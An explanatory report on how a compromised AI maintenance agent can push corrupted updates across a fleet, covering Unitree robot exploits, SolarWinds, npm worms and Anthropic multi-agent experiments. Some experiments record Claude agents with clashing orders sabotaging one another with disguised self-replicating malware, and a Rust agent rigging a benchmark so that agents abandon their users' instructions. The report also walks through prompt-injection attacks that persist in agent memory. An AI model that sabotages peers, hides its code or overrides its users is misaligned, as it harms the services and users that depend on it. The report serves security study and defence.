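# How one compromised maintenance agent can spread corrupted updates through a multi-agent system

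## Fleets, maintenance agents and software updates

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that exchange messages, share files or depend on one another's work. An agent here is a program or robot that observes, decides and acts with some independence. Warehouse robots that avoid one another in the aisles form such a system, as do software agents that split a programming job among themselves. Companies have begun to give part of the upkeep of these systems to maintenance agents, which are allowed to install software on other agents in the system or change their settings or instructions.

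A maintenance agent saves work because one agent can change many machines. An attacker who takes it over can change those machines too. A compromised agent is one whose behaviour an attacker controls, wholly or in part. Its blast radius is the set of machines or agents it can affect. The size of that set depends partly on permissions (what the agent may change) and partly on trust (what the other members accept from it without checking).

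### Agents and the agents that maintain them

Many current agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines such an agent as a system that goes beyond chatting to take in information from its environment, keep track of its state over many turns, plan and carry out a series of actions, and change its environment through software tools or messages to other agents. Memory and tools matter most for security because an agent that picks up a bad instruction can store it and act on it weeks later, whereas a chatbot with neither would give a bad answer.

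A fleet is a group of similar robots, vehicles or software agents that an operator manages together. Amazon has the largest robotic fleet, with its millionth robot deployed in mid-2025 and robots running in more than 300 buildings. An AI model named DeepFleet coordinates their movements, and Amazon expected it to improve the fleet's travel time by 10%. DeepFleet directs traffic, which is a different job from maintenance. *Optimizing robot traffic with efficient fleet management*, a product page from the mobile robot maker MiR, describes software that is closer to a maintenance agent. MiR Fleet lets staff program and configure a large fleet from a single station through a web page, then picks a robot for each job by position and availability. It is only loosely a maintenance agent because people still write the configuration, but it is already a central point of control for the fleet.

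Microsoft sells a more ambitious agent for software, the Azure SRE Agent (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running). It diagnoses faults in a customer's cloud systems and repairs them by restarting services, adding capacity or changing configurations. It starts with read-only permission. Once an administrator lets it make changes in a group of resources, it can manage everything in that group. Microsoft blocks a few kinds of command outright, including deletions and anything that touches the store of passwords and keys. These blocks prevent some of the worst outcomes, but a bad configuration can do plenty of harm without deleting anything.

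Permission and approval are separate controls in this product. According to Microsoft, a person must approve each infrastructure change in review mode, while in autonomous mode the agent acts immediately and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends review mode for incidents in production systems, but response plans and scheduled tasks use autonomous mode by default. Even in review mode, only infrastructure changes need approval, so the agent can send emails and post messages without it.

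AWS, Amazon's cloud business, divides the work differently. Its Ops Agent investigates faults and writes a repair plan that a second agent can carry out. Customers can add skill packages (bundles of instructions, sometimes with code, that give an agent a new ability), and other agents can send it requests. An attacker who corrupted its advice would still need a person or another agent to follow it. The protection this gives depends on how carefully the second agent or its supervisor reads the plan.

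### What an update is, and how it arrives

An update is any change sent to a running member of the system, whether program code, firmware (the built-in software that runs a device's hardware), a setting, a skill package or a standing instruction to a language model. The definition is broad because these changes often arrive by the same route. *A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2021) describes a design for updating small connected devices that can carry configuration data and keys as well as firmware. Altering one number in a robot's settings file can be as dangerous as altering its program.

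In the design by Moran and colleagues, an author writes the new firmware and passes it to the device operator, who decides whether to deploy it. A server stores the firmware with a manifest, a small protected file that records who made the update and which devices it fits. The device checks the manifest, downloads and checks the firmware, and restarts with the new version. The author is not allowed to upload files to the server or start an update. A maintenance agent that prepares, uploads and installs updates by itself removes that separation.

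Devices receive updates by pull or by push. With pull, each device periodically checks a server for updates and fetches any it finds. With push, the server side selects the devices that qualify and starts the update. Many systems combine the two, with the server announcing the update and the device fetching it. Moran and colleagues value push for its quick response, which matters when fixing a security hole. However, push also spreads a corrupted update quickly. With pull, the corrupted update stays in the repository until devices next check, so an operator who spots it before then can still remove it.

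Members accept updates without judging their content, for good reasons. Many devices have no screen and no user nearby, and some are in places that a technician cannot cheaply reach, so the update has to run unattended. Moran and colleagues list the decisions a device makes before installing an update. It checks whether the update comes from a trusted author, arrived intact, fits this device, and is older than the version already running (an old version may contain a known hole). It also decides practical matters such as when to install and where to store the file. None of these checks tests whether the new software will behave well. A small device could hardly run such a test, and even a powerful computer has no general method for working out what an arbitrary program will do, so the device relies on the source. Moran and colleagues therefore call an update "essentially authorized remote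 code execution", meaning that somebody elsewhere is allowed to run programs on the device.

Devices usually check an update's source with a digital signature, a short code that ties a file to the holder of a private key. The signer's software computes a fingerprint of the file, a fixed-length number that changes if even one character of the file changes, and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. A device that stores the matching public key can check that the signature matches the file, and nobody can feasibly forge a valid signature without the private key. A valid signature is therefore strong evidence that the key holder's system signed exactly this file, but it doesn't show that the file is harmless or that the key was still under its owner's control. In 2020, for example, customers of the software company SolarWinds installed properly signed updates to which attackers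 had added malicious code.

### A warehouse with 200 robots

An invented warehouse helps to keep the pieces apart. No such site exists, and its numbers are round so that the arithmetic stays easy.

The warehouse has 200 mobile robots that carry shelves, and one maintenance agent that can install software on all of them. A single repository holds the updates. Each robot sends status messages (its position, its battery level, any blocked aisles) to five neighbouring robots, which use them to plan their routes. That makes 1,000 one-way links among the robots, plus 200 from the maintenance agent.

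The maintenance agent is run by a language model. The agent reads fault reports from technicians and outside suppliers, picks or prepares an update, signs it with its own key, and pushes it to the robots. Letting the agent hold the key saves a step but is risky, because whoever controls the agent can also sign updates. An update from the agent reaches 200 robots, while a message from an ordinary robot directly reaches only five others.

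A compromised member of this system can send three kinds of harmful message.

| Message | What it changes at the receiving end | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted update | The receiver's software, settings or instructions, until someone replaces them | New settings make all 200 robots brake later |
| False data | The information on which the receiver's sound software works | A robot reports a clear aisle as blocked, and its five neighbours take a detour |
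| Harmful command | What the receiver does now | An order sends a group of robots to park in front of a fire exit |

Each kind of message goes through a different check, or none at all. The robot installs an update if its signature and manifest are valid. It carries out a command if the sender is authorized to give it, as the maintenance agent is.

False data is harder to stop because uncompromised software can do the wrong thing with it. The second version of the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used toolkit for building robots, has security features that confirm each participant's identity, limit what each may do, and encrypt the traffic. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) points out that these protections begin only when a message enters the secure channel, and that they do not establish that the data match the robot's physical state. A compromised robot can therefore falsely report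 a blocked aisle over a secure connection.

Attackers can combine the kinds. Stuxnet, the worm that targeted industrial controllers in Iran's uranium enrichment programme, sent unauthorised commands to the machinery while feeding false readings to the monitoring systems.

### Prompt injection

Language models do not reliably separate data from commands. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to the programmer Simon Willison, who coined it in September 2022 after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the application. In the indirect form, which appeared in 2023, the attacker hides it in a web page, email or document that the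 model later retrieves for someone else. One such page can affect every user whose application reads it. A 2026 essay drawn from the same work, also titled *The Promptware Kill Chain* and published on Schneier on Security, attributes the problem to the design of the models. A language model processes its operator's instructions, a user's email and a retrieved document as one sequence of text, with no built-in way to mark which parts are instructions.

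Injected text does not always succeed, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. An attacker who wants something the model would refuse must also get around that training. But Brodt and colleagues add that injection alone may be enough when the text asks for something the model would do anyway. A maintenance agent routinely installs software and changes settings, so an injected request to do either looks like ordinary work.

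### Where the attacker stands

How an attack proceeds depends on what access the attacker starts with. The weakest attacker is an outsider who can only send input. In the warehouse, this might be a supplier who fills in a fault report. The outsider has no account or password, so the attack works only if an agent mishandles what it reads.

An attacker with stolen credentials (a password, an access token or a signing key) does not need to trick a model. With a technician's login, the attacker can do whatever the technician is allowed to do, and the actions appear in the system's records as the technician's. If the technician can restart robots but not publish updates, the same limits apply to the attacker.

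An attacker in full control of one member of the system can change its software, read everything stored on it, including any keys, and send messages in its name. Taking over a robot gives the attacker direct access to the route planning of five neighbours, whereas the maintenance agent gives direct access to the whole fleet's software. Other agents may do little to stop the attack. In Chu's survey, agents typically trust a message from a fellow agent because of the sender's role or rank, which a takeover doesn't change.

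Chu also includes supply-chain attackers, who tamper with a model, tool or software component before the victim receives it. In the warehouse, such an attacker might corrupt a package on its way to the repository and gain control of whatever installs it. An outsider may also move to a stronger position by submitting a fault report that leads the maintenance agent to reveal a password, which may in turn lead to full control.

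### One attack in four stages

An attack that starts with one agent and damages many has four stages: entry, persistence, spread and damage. Brodt and colleagues divide such attacks into seven stages, adding the bypassing of a model's safety training, the search for what the agent can reach, and remote control by the attacker. They reviewed 36 studies and real incidents and found many that went through at least four of the seven. The paper's abstract gives the number as 21 or more and its introduction as 15 or more, so the exact count is uncertain.

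One demonstration that Schneier on Security recounts fits the shorter scheme well. Researchers put instructions into the title of a Google Calendar invitation, and Google's assistant read them when the user asked about upcoming meetings. The instructions persisted because the invitation stayed in the user's workspace. The assistant then opened a second application, Zoom, and the attack ended with a covert live stream of the user. The researchers did not demonstrate remote control or a search for further targets.

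In the warehouse example, the attacker is an outsider with access to the suppliers' fault-report form. The attacker gains entry when the maintenance agent reads a report and its language model treats part of the text as an instruction. The agent then saves a note in its long-term memory that recommends a new braking setting for the robots. The note gives the attack persistence because it remains after a clerk deletes the report and after the agent restarts.

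The bad setting spreads at the next round of maintenance, when the agent puts it into an update, signs it and pushes it to all 200 robots. Each robot installs the update because it comes from a trusted author, the file is intact, it is for the right model of robot and its version number is newer. Robots carrying heavy shelves then brake too late and hit racks, one another or people. The attacker has filled in one form and has never connected to a robot. If the staff restore the old setting on all 200 robots but overlook the note in the agent's memory, the next round of maintenance may install the bad setting again.

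## How each added agent gives an attacker another way in

The attacker in the warehouse got in because one agent mishandled a form. That form was an entry point, a place where an outsider's input, code or credentials can reach an agent. Agents that read outside text, answer radio signals or log in to a server all have entry points, so a larger system usually gives an attacker more places to try.

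### The chance of at least one breach

Suppose that an attacker has a chance p of breaching any given agent within a year. The agent then has a chance of 1 − p of getting through the year safely. Suppose also that the agents' failures are independent, so that a breach of one makes a breach of another neither more nor less likely. Two agents both stay safe with a chance of (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n agents all stay safe with a chance of (1 − p)^n. In every other case the attacker has breached at least one of them, and the chance of that is

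1 − (1 − p)^n

If an attacker has an independent 1% chance of breaching each agent, the chance of breaching at least one is 9.6% with 10 agents, 63.4% with 100 and 86.6% with 200. It passes 50% at 69 agents. The 1% figure is illustrative, and a real value would depend on the attacker, the software and the length of time. An operator who wants 200 agents to carry no more risk of a breach than 10 would have to cut the chance for each agent from 1% to 0.05%.

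Each added agent raises the chance of at least one breach by less than the one before. The first adds one percentage point, while the 200th adds only 0.14 points, because by then the attacker has probably already breached another agent. The expected number of breached agents, n × p, still rises in a straight line, from 2 for 200 agents to 20 for 2,000. At this value of p, at least one breach is close to certain in a fleet of thousands, so the operator's main worry becomes what a breached agent can do.

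### Unequal agents and shared failures

The formula treats all agents as equally exposed, which they rarely are. When their chances of breach differ, the chance of at least one breach is 1 minus the product of each agent's chance of staying safe. In the warehouse, only the maintenance agent reads text from outsiders. If the attacker has a 5% chance of breaching the maintenance agent and a 0.01% chance of breaching each robot, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9999^200, or 6.9%. The 200 robots together add less than two percentage points to the maintenance agent's 5%.

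The agents differ even more in how much an attacker gains by breaching them. A rough measure of the danger from each agent is its chance of breach multiplied by the number of robots it can directly affect. For the maintenance agent, that is 5% × 200, or 10 robots. An ordinary robot can affect itself and five neighbours, which gives 0.0006 robots for each one and 0.12 for the whole fleet. By this measure, the maintenance agent accounts for nearly 99% of the danger. What an added agent is allowed to read and change therefore matters much more than the number of agents. A second maintenance agent with the same exposure would raise the chance of a breach from 6.9% to 11.5%, whereas 200 more robots would raise it only to 8.7%.

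The independence assumption is less reliable because it fails whenever agents share something an attacker can exploit, such as a program, a password or a supplier. In the table below, each of 200 agents has a 1% chance of breach, and only the correlation between their failures varies. In the middle row, about half of each agent's risk comes from a flaw that lets an attacker into all 200 at once.

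| Source of each agent's 1% risk | Chance of at least one breach | Expected number of breached agents | Chance that all 200 fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate flaws | 86.6% | 2 | Practically zero |
| Half separate, half shared | About 64% | 2 | About 0.5% |
| One shared flaw | 1% | 2 | 1% |

Sharing makes breaches rarer but much larger. The simple formula overstates how often an attacker gets into a fleet of identical machines, and it doesn't measure how bad the result may be. In the bottom row, an extra agent adds another victim without giving the attacker a new way in.

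### Links, and agents with no outside contact

Once inside, an attacker can use the connections between agents. A system of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 possible links, because each agent can link to n − 1 others and each link is shared by two agents. Ten agents have 45 possible links, 100 have 4,950 and 200 have 19,900, so doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the number of possible links.

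Most systems use only a small fraction of the maximum number of links the formula gives. The warehouse's 201 agents could have 20,100 links, or 40,200 if each direction counts separately. They use 1,200 one-way links, about 3% of the 40,200. The actual number depends on the network's design, and an operator can keep it low, for example by dividing the network into segments.

Many agents have no contact with outsiders, so they add no direct way in. Each has a p of zero, which multiplies the product by 1 and leaves the result unchanged. But an attacker can still reach such an agent through a peer. If a warehouse robot has no entry point of its own but accepts every update from a maintenance agent with a 5% chance of breach, an attacker has a 5% chance of being able to replace the robot's software.

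Agents are also less isolated than a network plan may suggest, because robots have radios. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a database of known flaws in robots, drones and their AI software on 2 December 2026. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), attackers could use 897 of the 1,134 flaws assessed (79.1%) over a network or from nearby, and only 8 required somebody to touch the hardware. Of the 255 records specific to robots, 127 had confirmed evidence of a fix. These figures cover only flaws that researchers have found and published in the products they chose to study, so they can't supply a value for p. They do give operators a reason to check any claim that nobody can get near a robot from outside.

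The peer may even belong to the attacker. A researcher known as tokay0 bought two Shark robot vacuums and extracted the digital certificate from one of them, a file that proves the device's identity to Amazon's cloud. Shark's maker, SharkNinja, had not limited each certificate to its own device, so tokay0 could use one vacuum's certificate to run commands on others in the same cloud region, Tom's Hardware reported. He obtained the second vacuum's camera feed, map of the home and Wi-Fi password. In 24 hours he saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers in one region, and about 674,000 of them replied in a way linked to the command feature. He took over only his own machine. SharkNinja fixed the permissions on its servers on 20 July 2026, more than four months after his first report.

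The probability formula is of little use for a fleet of consumer robot vacuums. Anyone who buys a vacuum controls at least one member of the fleet, so the chance of a hostile member is effectively 100%, and the risk depends on what one member is allowed to do to the rest. Someone can even take over other members without hostile intent. Schneier noted in *Hacking a Robot Vacuum* (2026) that somebody trying to control his own DJI vacuum ended up in control of about 7,000 around the world.

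### One flaw in every Unitree robot

Using the same software in every machine makes it cheaper to write and test, and lets a manufacturer repair all the machines with one update. But an attacker who has worked out how to enter one machine can usually enter the rest the same way. For example, the robot maker Ecovacs protected the Bluetooth messages of its vacuums and lawnmowers with one fixed key. According to the vulnerability database GCVE, an attacker within radio range could control any robot that used that key.

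The best-documented cases involve Unitree, a Chinese company whose walking robots are cheap enough for laboratories, universities and some police forces to buy. On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a set of flaws called UniPwn. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) lists the affected models as the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. New owners use Bluetooth to connect these robots to Wi-Fi. The robots encrypted that exchange with keys that Unitree had written into the software, and Makris had made those keys public in July. Anyone who had the keys could pass a robot's identity check, then use another flaw in the Wi-Fi setup to take complete control of the robot.

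Unitree's robot dog and humanoid have the same security flaw because all Unitree models use firmware derived from one codebase, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity agency's copy of the international catalogue of software flaws. The Go2 and G1 firmware are the codebase's two main branches. Even buying a mixture of Unitree models would not have protected an owner.

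UniPwn was also suited to a worm, which is code or text that makes each infected host infect others without further action by the attacker. The robots could walk, and they had the Bluetooth radios needed to attack one another. The security group AHA! issued one of the official identifiers for the flaws, and its advisory, *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), gives the example of a robot that police send into a hostage situation. The hostage-taker takes control of it over Bluetooth and walks it back towards other robots. Those robots fall under the same control as they come into range, through a Bluetooth link that no plan of the police force's computer network would include.

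This was a scenario, and the demonstration that Makris and Finisterre published only rebooted a robot. The one report of actual spread comes from the investment firm Activant Capital, in *Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026). The firm reports that a security team took over a G1 on stage in Shanghai in late 2025, made it hit a mannequin, and watched the exploit pass to other robots nearby. The account is second-hand and includes little information about how reliably the exploit spread.

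Unitree was slow to respond. The researchers first contacted it on 14 May 2025. According to AHA!'s timeline, the company said on 20 July that a fix might take years, and it stopped answering them that month. Nine days after publication, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. On 7 October, AHA! confirmed that the recent updates did not remove the flaw. In the meantime, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised owners to turn Bluetooth off and use an isolated Wi-Fi network.

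In December 2025, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao presented another shared weakness at a Chaos Computer Club event. According to the club's programme, a flaw in Unitree's cloud management service let them take over any G1 robot connected to the internet, even outside radio range. The following February, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) recorded that Unitree protected its firmware updates with key material that outsiders could obtain, apparently for all its current models. An outsider could therefore alter an update that a robot would still trust, although nobody had publicly documented a way to insert such an update into Unitree's update process.

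Olivier Laflamme spent about three months on the G1 robot and published his findings, under the name UniBLEed, on 27 August 2026. He found two ways to take complete control of the computer that moves the robot, one from the local network and one from within Bluetooth range. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) covers the network route, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) covers the Bluetooth route. Both records list the G1 EDU, the research version, with firmware up to 1.5.2, and rate the severity as high.

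Unlike UniPwn, the Bluetooth route required a key for the particular robot. Only Unitree's cloud service could unlock that key, but it did so for any logged-in Unitree customer without checking that the customer owned the robot. With the key, an attacker could reach further flaws in the robot's own software. A compromised G1 could then attack the next, "and so on indefinitely", according to the Novel Bits newsletter's *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026).

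The claim that the infection can spread "indefinitely" goes well beyond the test. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), Laflamme tried the spread on two G1 robots in one room. This establishes one step, from an infected robot to a healthy one, but doesn't show how often that step would fail, how robots with other firmware would react, or how far a chain would get in a building where the robots move in and out of range. Paganini, in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026), also considers the real-world reach unclear, but points out that dozens of G1s may work close together in a warehouse or on a campus.

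Unitree handled this report much better. It added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July, before Laflamme published, and The Hacker News reports that the change breaks the exact attack he demonstrated. An attacker would now need an account tied to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. The flaws inside the robot were harder to fix, and at the end of August nobody had confirmed a firmware version that fixed them. Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., it reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it. He praised the company's security team, which had paid him $5,000 by August and $6,700 in all by December.

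The two disclosures also show that the location of a shared component affects both how an attacker can use it and how it can be fixed. In UniPwn, the shared key was inside the robots, so an attacker could use it without contacting a server, and every robot needed new firmware before it was safe. Laflamme's attack required a new request to Unitree's servers for each victim. The flaw exposed every G1, but one change on those servers protected them all against the attack, including those whose owners never install updates.

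Shared flaws also give an attacker more reason to spend time looking for them. Three months is a long time to spend on one $20,000 robot, but it is worthwhile if the result opens every robot with the same flaw, and AI is making the search easier. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes how Anthropic gave 45 agents running its model Claude Mythos Preview a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They found 266. Anthropic does this work to get flaws repaired, but an attacker could use the same ability, so any fixed value of p will soon be out of date.

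### Copies of one model make the same choices

Software agents with different jobs and passwords can still share a weakness, because many of them run on the same language model. In an early version of one experiment described in Anthropic's post, 30 agents built on one model started writing a computer game at the same time. Each had to name its branch, the separate copy of the code it would work on. Although a branch can have almost any name, 18 of the 30 agents chose "mvp-game-loop".

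Agents also made similar choices in less technical tasks. Agents in a writers' workshop, given no subject, repeatedly called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents each to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects then ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

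The tendency of agents to make the same choice is harmless when it produces duplicate story titles, but it can bring down a shared service. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon all began asking the system for a place about 30 times a second. This made some sense for one agent but was ruinous when the others did it too. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

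A prompt injection that works on one copy of a model will probably work on many, though this is an inference, since Anthropic's experiments measured what agents chose when nobody was attacking them. Anthropic also expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude. Still, an attacker can test an injection privately on a copy of the same model and send it only once it works, much as Laflamme could study his own G1.

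The copies vary somewhat, since 12 of the 30 agents chose another branch name, but this variation doesn't help the defender much. Suppose that an injected instruction succeeds only one time in ten, independently for each agent. An attacker who sends it to 30 agents then has a 95.8% chance of at least one success, by the earlier formula with p at 10%. So a shared weakness can raise p for every agent, while the remaining randomness gives the attacker a new chance with each one. Mixing models would make a single text less likely to work everywhere, but it would also expose the system to each model's separate flaws. That may be a good tradeoff for a low-privilege fleet, but it is a worse one for maintenance agents, where a single breach is already serious.

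### Agents that sabotage one another without an attacker

Every hostile agent described so far had an outsider behind it, but Anthropic also found agents turning on one another only because they had contradictory orders. The company had noticed such behaviour in real use and built an experiment to study it.

Each trial used three copies of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). All three had to rewrite the same program, which ran on a fourth machine, but each had to use a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed, and to each agent the others' work looked like somebody undoing its own. Anthropic ran 120 trials per model and let the agents work for four hours in each.

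Every model Anthropic tested quickly treated the others' changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage the other agents. Agents disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly searched for a rival's processes and shut them down. Some disguised their code as a rival's. One copy of Opus 4.8 gave its attack program a harmless-looking name so that the others would not find it. Anthropic describes the tools as increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware. Nobody had asked the agents to do any of this; they had been told to finish a migration and had enough access to the shared machine to remove whatever interfered.

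Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups. A trial ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a solution. The rest never settled. The models differed widely:

- Most trials with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the older models, ended by force or did not settle within the four hours.
- Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.
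- With Mythos 5, 98% of trials ended in a truce.

In many of the successful trials, the agents realized they had conflicting orders, removed their malicious code, left written apologies and asked for a human to step in. A copy of Opus 4.8 wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon" (a daemon is a program that runs in the background).

The 98% figure is encouraging, but it only measures how the trials ended. In some trials with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force and only later reversed what it had done. Anthropic notes that more capable models can take forceful action faster but are not necessarily better coordinated. An hour of lockouts on a server that customers were using would be an outage even if an agent later apologized. In the warehouse, two maintenance agents could spend that hour replacing each other's braking settings on 200 moving robots.

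A truce between agents can also leave their users without what they asked for. In several Mythos 5 trials, the agents held a contest to see which of three languages gave the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. This was better than sabotage, but the agents had made a decision that belonged to their users.

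The entry formula omits this risk because it counts only breaches by outsiders. Such a conflict needs two agents with power over the same thing, so the number of possible conflicts grows with the number of pairs, as the number of links does. Two maintenance agents form one pair, and ten form 45. An operator can avoid most of these conflicts by giving each machine a single maintainer. Where that isn't practical, Anthropic's results offer limited reassurance, because all three agents in every trial were copies of the same model, and agents from different developers might find it harder to agree on a truce.

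## How a corrupted update passes from one maintainer to many machines

An attacker who controls a maintenance agent can compromise the machines it maintains without breaking into them, because they already install the updates it sends. An update goes through eight steps before it runs on a machine, and a compromised maintainer can interfere at each one.

### From writing to running

An author writes the change, and a build program turns the source code into a file that machines can run. A signing program signs the file, and somebody publishes it in a repository with its manifest. Each machine fetches the file, checks it, installs it and runs it. In the warehouse, the maintenance agent handles every step up to publication and also tells the robots when to fetch the file.

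| Step | What a compromised maintenance agent could do | What a robot would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Put a harmful setting or instruction into the source | Nothing, because it never receives the source |
| Building | Leave the source clean and swap a file during the build | Nothing |
| Signing | Sign the harmful file with the genuine key | Nothing, because the signature is valid |
| Publishing | Give the file a higher version number and a manifest that covers every robot | A new version, as with any release |
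| Fetching | Send robots to another server, or withhold a repair | An unfamiliar address, if the robot keeps a list of allowed ones |
| Checking | Use one valid update to add the attacker's key to the robot's trusted keys | Nothing, if the robot lets updates change those keys |
| Installing | Install on all robots at once, when few staff are present | An ordinary restart |
| Running | Delay the harmful behaviour, or switch off the robot's logs | Perhaps odd readings, but the new software is in control by then |

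The robot's own checks come too late to catch the corruption. When the file arrives, the robot compares it with a manifest and a signature that the compromised agent made, so the file passes.

Suppose the correct settings file makes robots brake three metres from an obstacle, and a corrupted one makes them brake at one metre. The agent's key produces a valid signature for either file, because the fingerprint depends only on the characters in the file, not on how a robot will use them. The signature lets a robot detect changes made to the file after signing, but not anything that went wrong before then.

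People can catch a harmful change earlier by reading the source code or testing the finished file. But reading the source helps only if the build program uses the same source that the reviewers read. The attackers who broke into SolarWinds got around such review by swapping in different source during the build.

### The SolarWinds attack of 2020

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that many US federal agencies used to monitor their networks and manage the devices on them. According to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the attackers had entered SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019. The US government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

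SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* places the tampering in the automated system that built Orion, where the attackers did a test run in October 2019. They did not change the stored source code. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by a security firm that helped with the investigation, describes the tool they used for the real attack. When a build of Orion began, the tool replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor (a hidden way in). It then restored the original, so a developer who read the source before or after the build would have found nothing wrong. The tool also checked that the replacement would fit, because a failed build would have led developers to investigate.

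SolarWinds then signed and published the result in the usual way. Customers could be at risk without switching off signature checks or visiting a fake website, according to BTW Media's *SolarWinds Orion and the build system compromise that turned a trusted update*. The corrupted updates were available from late March to early June 2020. After installation, the malicious file stayed inactive for about two weeks, then gathered information about the system and contacted the attackers' servers. A security firm first found evidence of the campaign in November, about eight months after the first corrupted release.

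Nearly 18,000 customers could have received a corrupted update, but SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them. Some customers downloaded the update but never installed it. Others installed it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor could not reach the attackers. Among the rest, very few servers communicated with the attackers' server. SolarWinds estimated this last point from a sample of internet address records, and US government estimates are consistent with it. The victims were customers of high intelligence value, and a National Security Council official told GAO that they included nine federal agencies.

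The number is small more because of the attackers' goals than because of any limit in the update. Spies have to sort through what they steal, so each extra victim adds work and makes discovery more likely. GAO notes that the same access would have allowed far more destructive operations. A corrupted braking setting needs no follow-up by the attacker. Every warehouse robot that installed it would brake late, even without an internet connection.

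SolarWinds has since begun building its software in three separate environments, with different credentials for each, and comparing the results. An attacker would have to make the same change in all three to go unnoticed.

### How a package worm spreads

A package worm turns some of its victims into new distributors, whereas SolarWinds' customers received the backdoor but didn't pass it on to their own customers.

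Developers build much of their software from packages that other people publish in public registries. The largest registry is npm, which hosts packages for the programming language JavaScript and is owned by the code-hosting company GitHub. According to GitHub, developers publish more than 30,000 packages there each day. npm also fetches the other packages that a package depends on, so a developer who asks for one may receive hundreds. Many packages contain a script that runs automatically during installation, so a single command fetches, checks and installs the package and runs code from it.

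The worm repeats four steps:

1. A developer or an automated build system installs a poisoned package, and its malicious code runs.
2. The code searches the machine for credentials, including tokens for publishing on npm (a token works like a password for programs).
3. It uses a stolen token to add itself to other packages that the victim may publish, and releases new versions of them.
4. Other people install those versions.

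The attacker has nothing more to do after the first poisoned package. Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, adds that the worm raises each package's version number by the smallest step, as a maintainer would for a minor fix. Many projects accept such fixes automatically.

Most people who install a package cannot publish anything that others use. The worm may steal their passwords, but it can't use their accounts to poison more packages. NHS England warned in an alert about a 2026 version that the malware can enter other projects if the compromised environment has permission to publish packages or access other repositories. A maintainer of 50 popular packages is therefore a far more useful victim than 50 ordinary users. In the warehouse, that victim would be the maintenance agent, which holds the signing key.

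### Shai-Hulud and its successors

The first large worm of this kind on npm was called Shai-Hulud. It began with a package named @ctrl/tinycolor, according to CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025), an alert from the country's cybersecurity agency. The worm looked for GitHub tokens and for keys to Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, adds that the worm uploaded what it stole to a public GitHub repository, where other criminals could also have found it.

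Reports differ on the size of this wave. On 23 September, CISA counted more than 500 packages and CSA Singapore more than 180. Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* reports 195 packages and more than 500 malicious versions. CISA's figure is probably a count of versions, since the worm could poison the same package more than once.

GitHub learned of the attack on 14 September 2025. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) describes two measures that ended it. GitHub removed the poisoned packages, which it also counts as more than 500, and blocked new uploads that contained known traces of the worm. The block mattered most because it stopped the third step of the loop even where the worm still had valid tokens. However, it worked only against code that GitHub could recognise, and a modified worm arrived within about two months. NCSC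 New Zealand's *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) reported almost 500 affected packages on 25 November. NHS England warned that if the modified worm found no credentials to steal and no way to send data out, it deleted the files in the user's home directory.

Tenable's *Mini Shai-Hulud* lists a third generation of the worm in March 2026 and a fourth, called Mini Shai-Hulud, in April. The security company Socket dates the start of the fourth to 29 April, according to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*. This generation first hit packages related to the business software company SAP, and on 11 May it reached TanStack, a popular family of tools for building websites. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages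 in six minutes.

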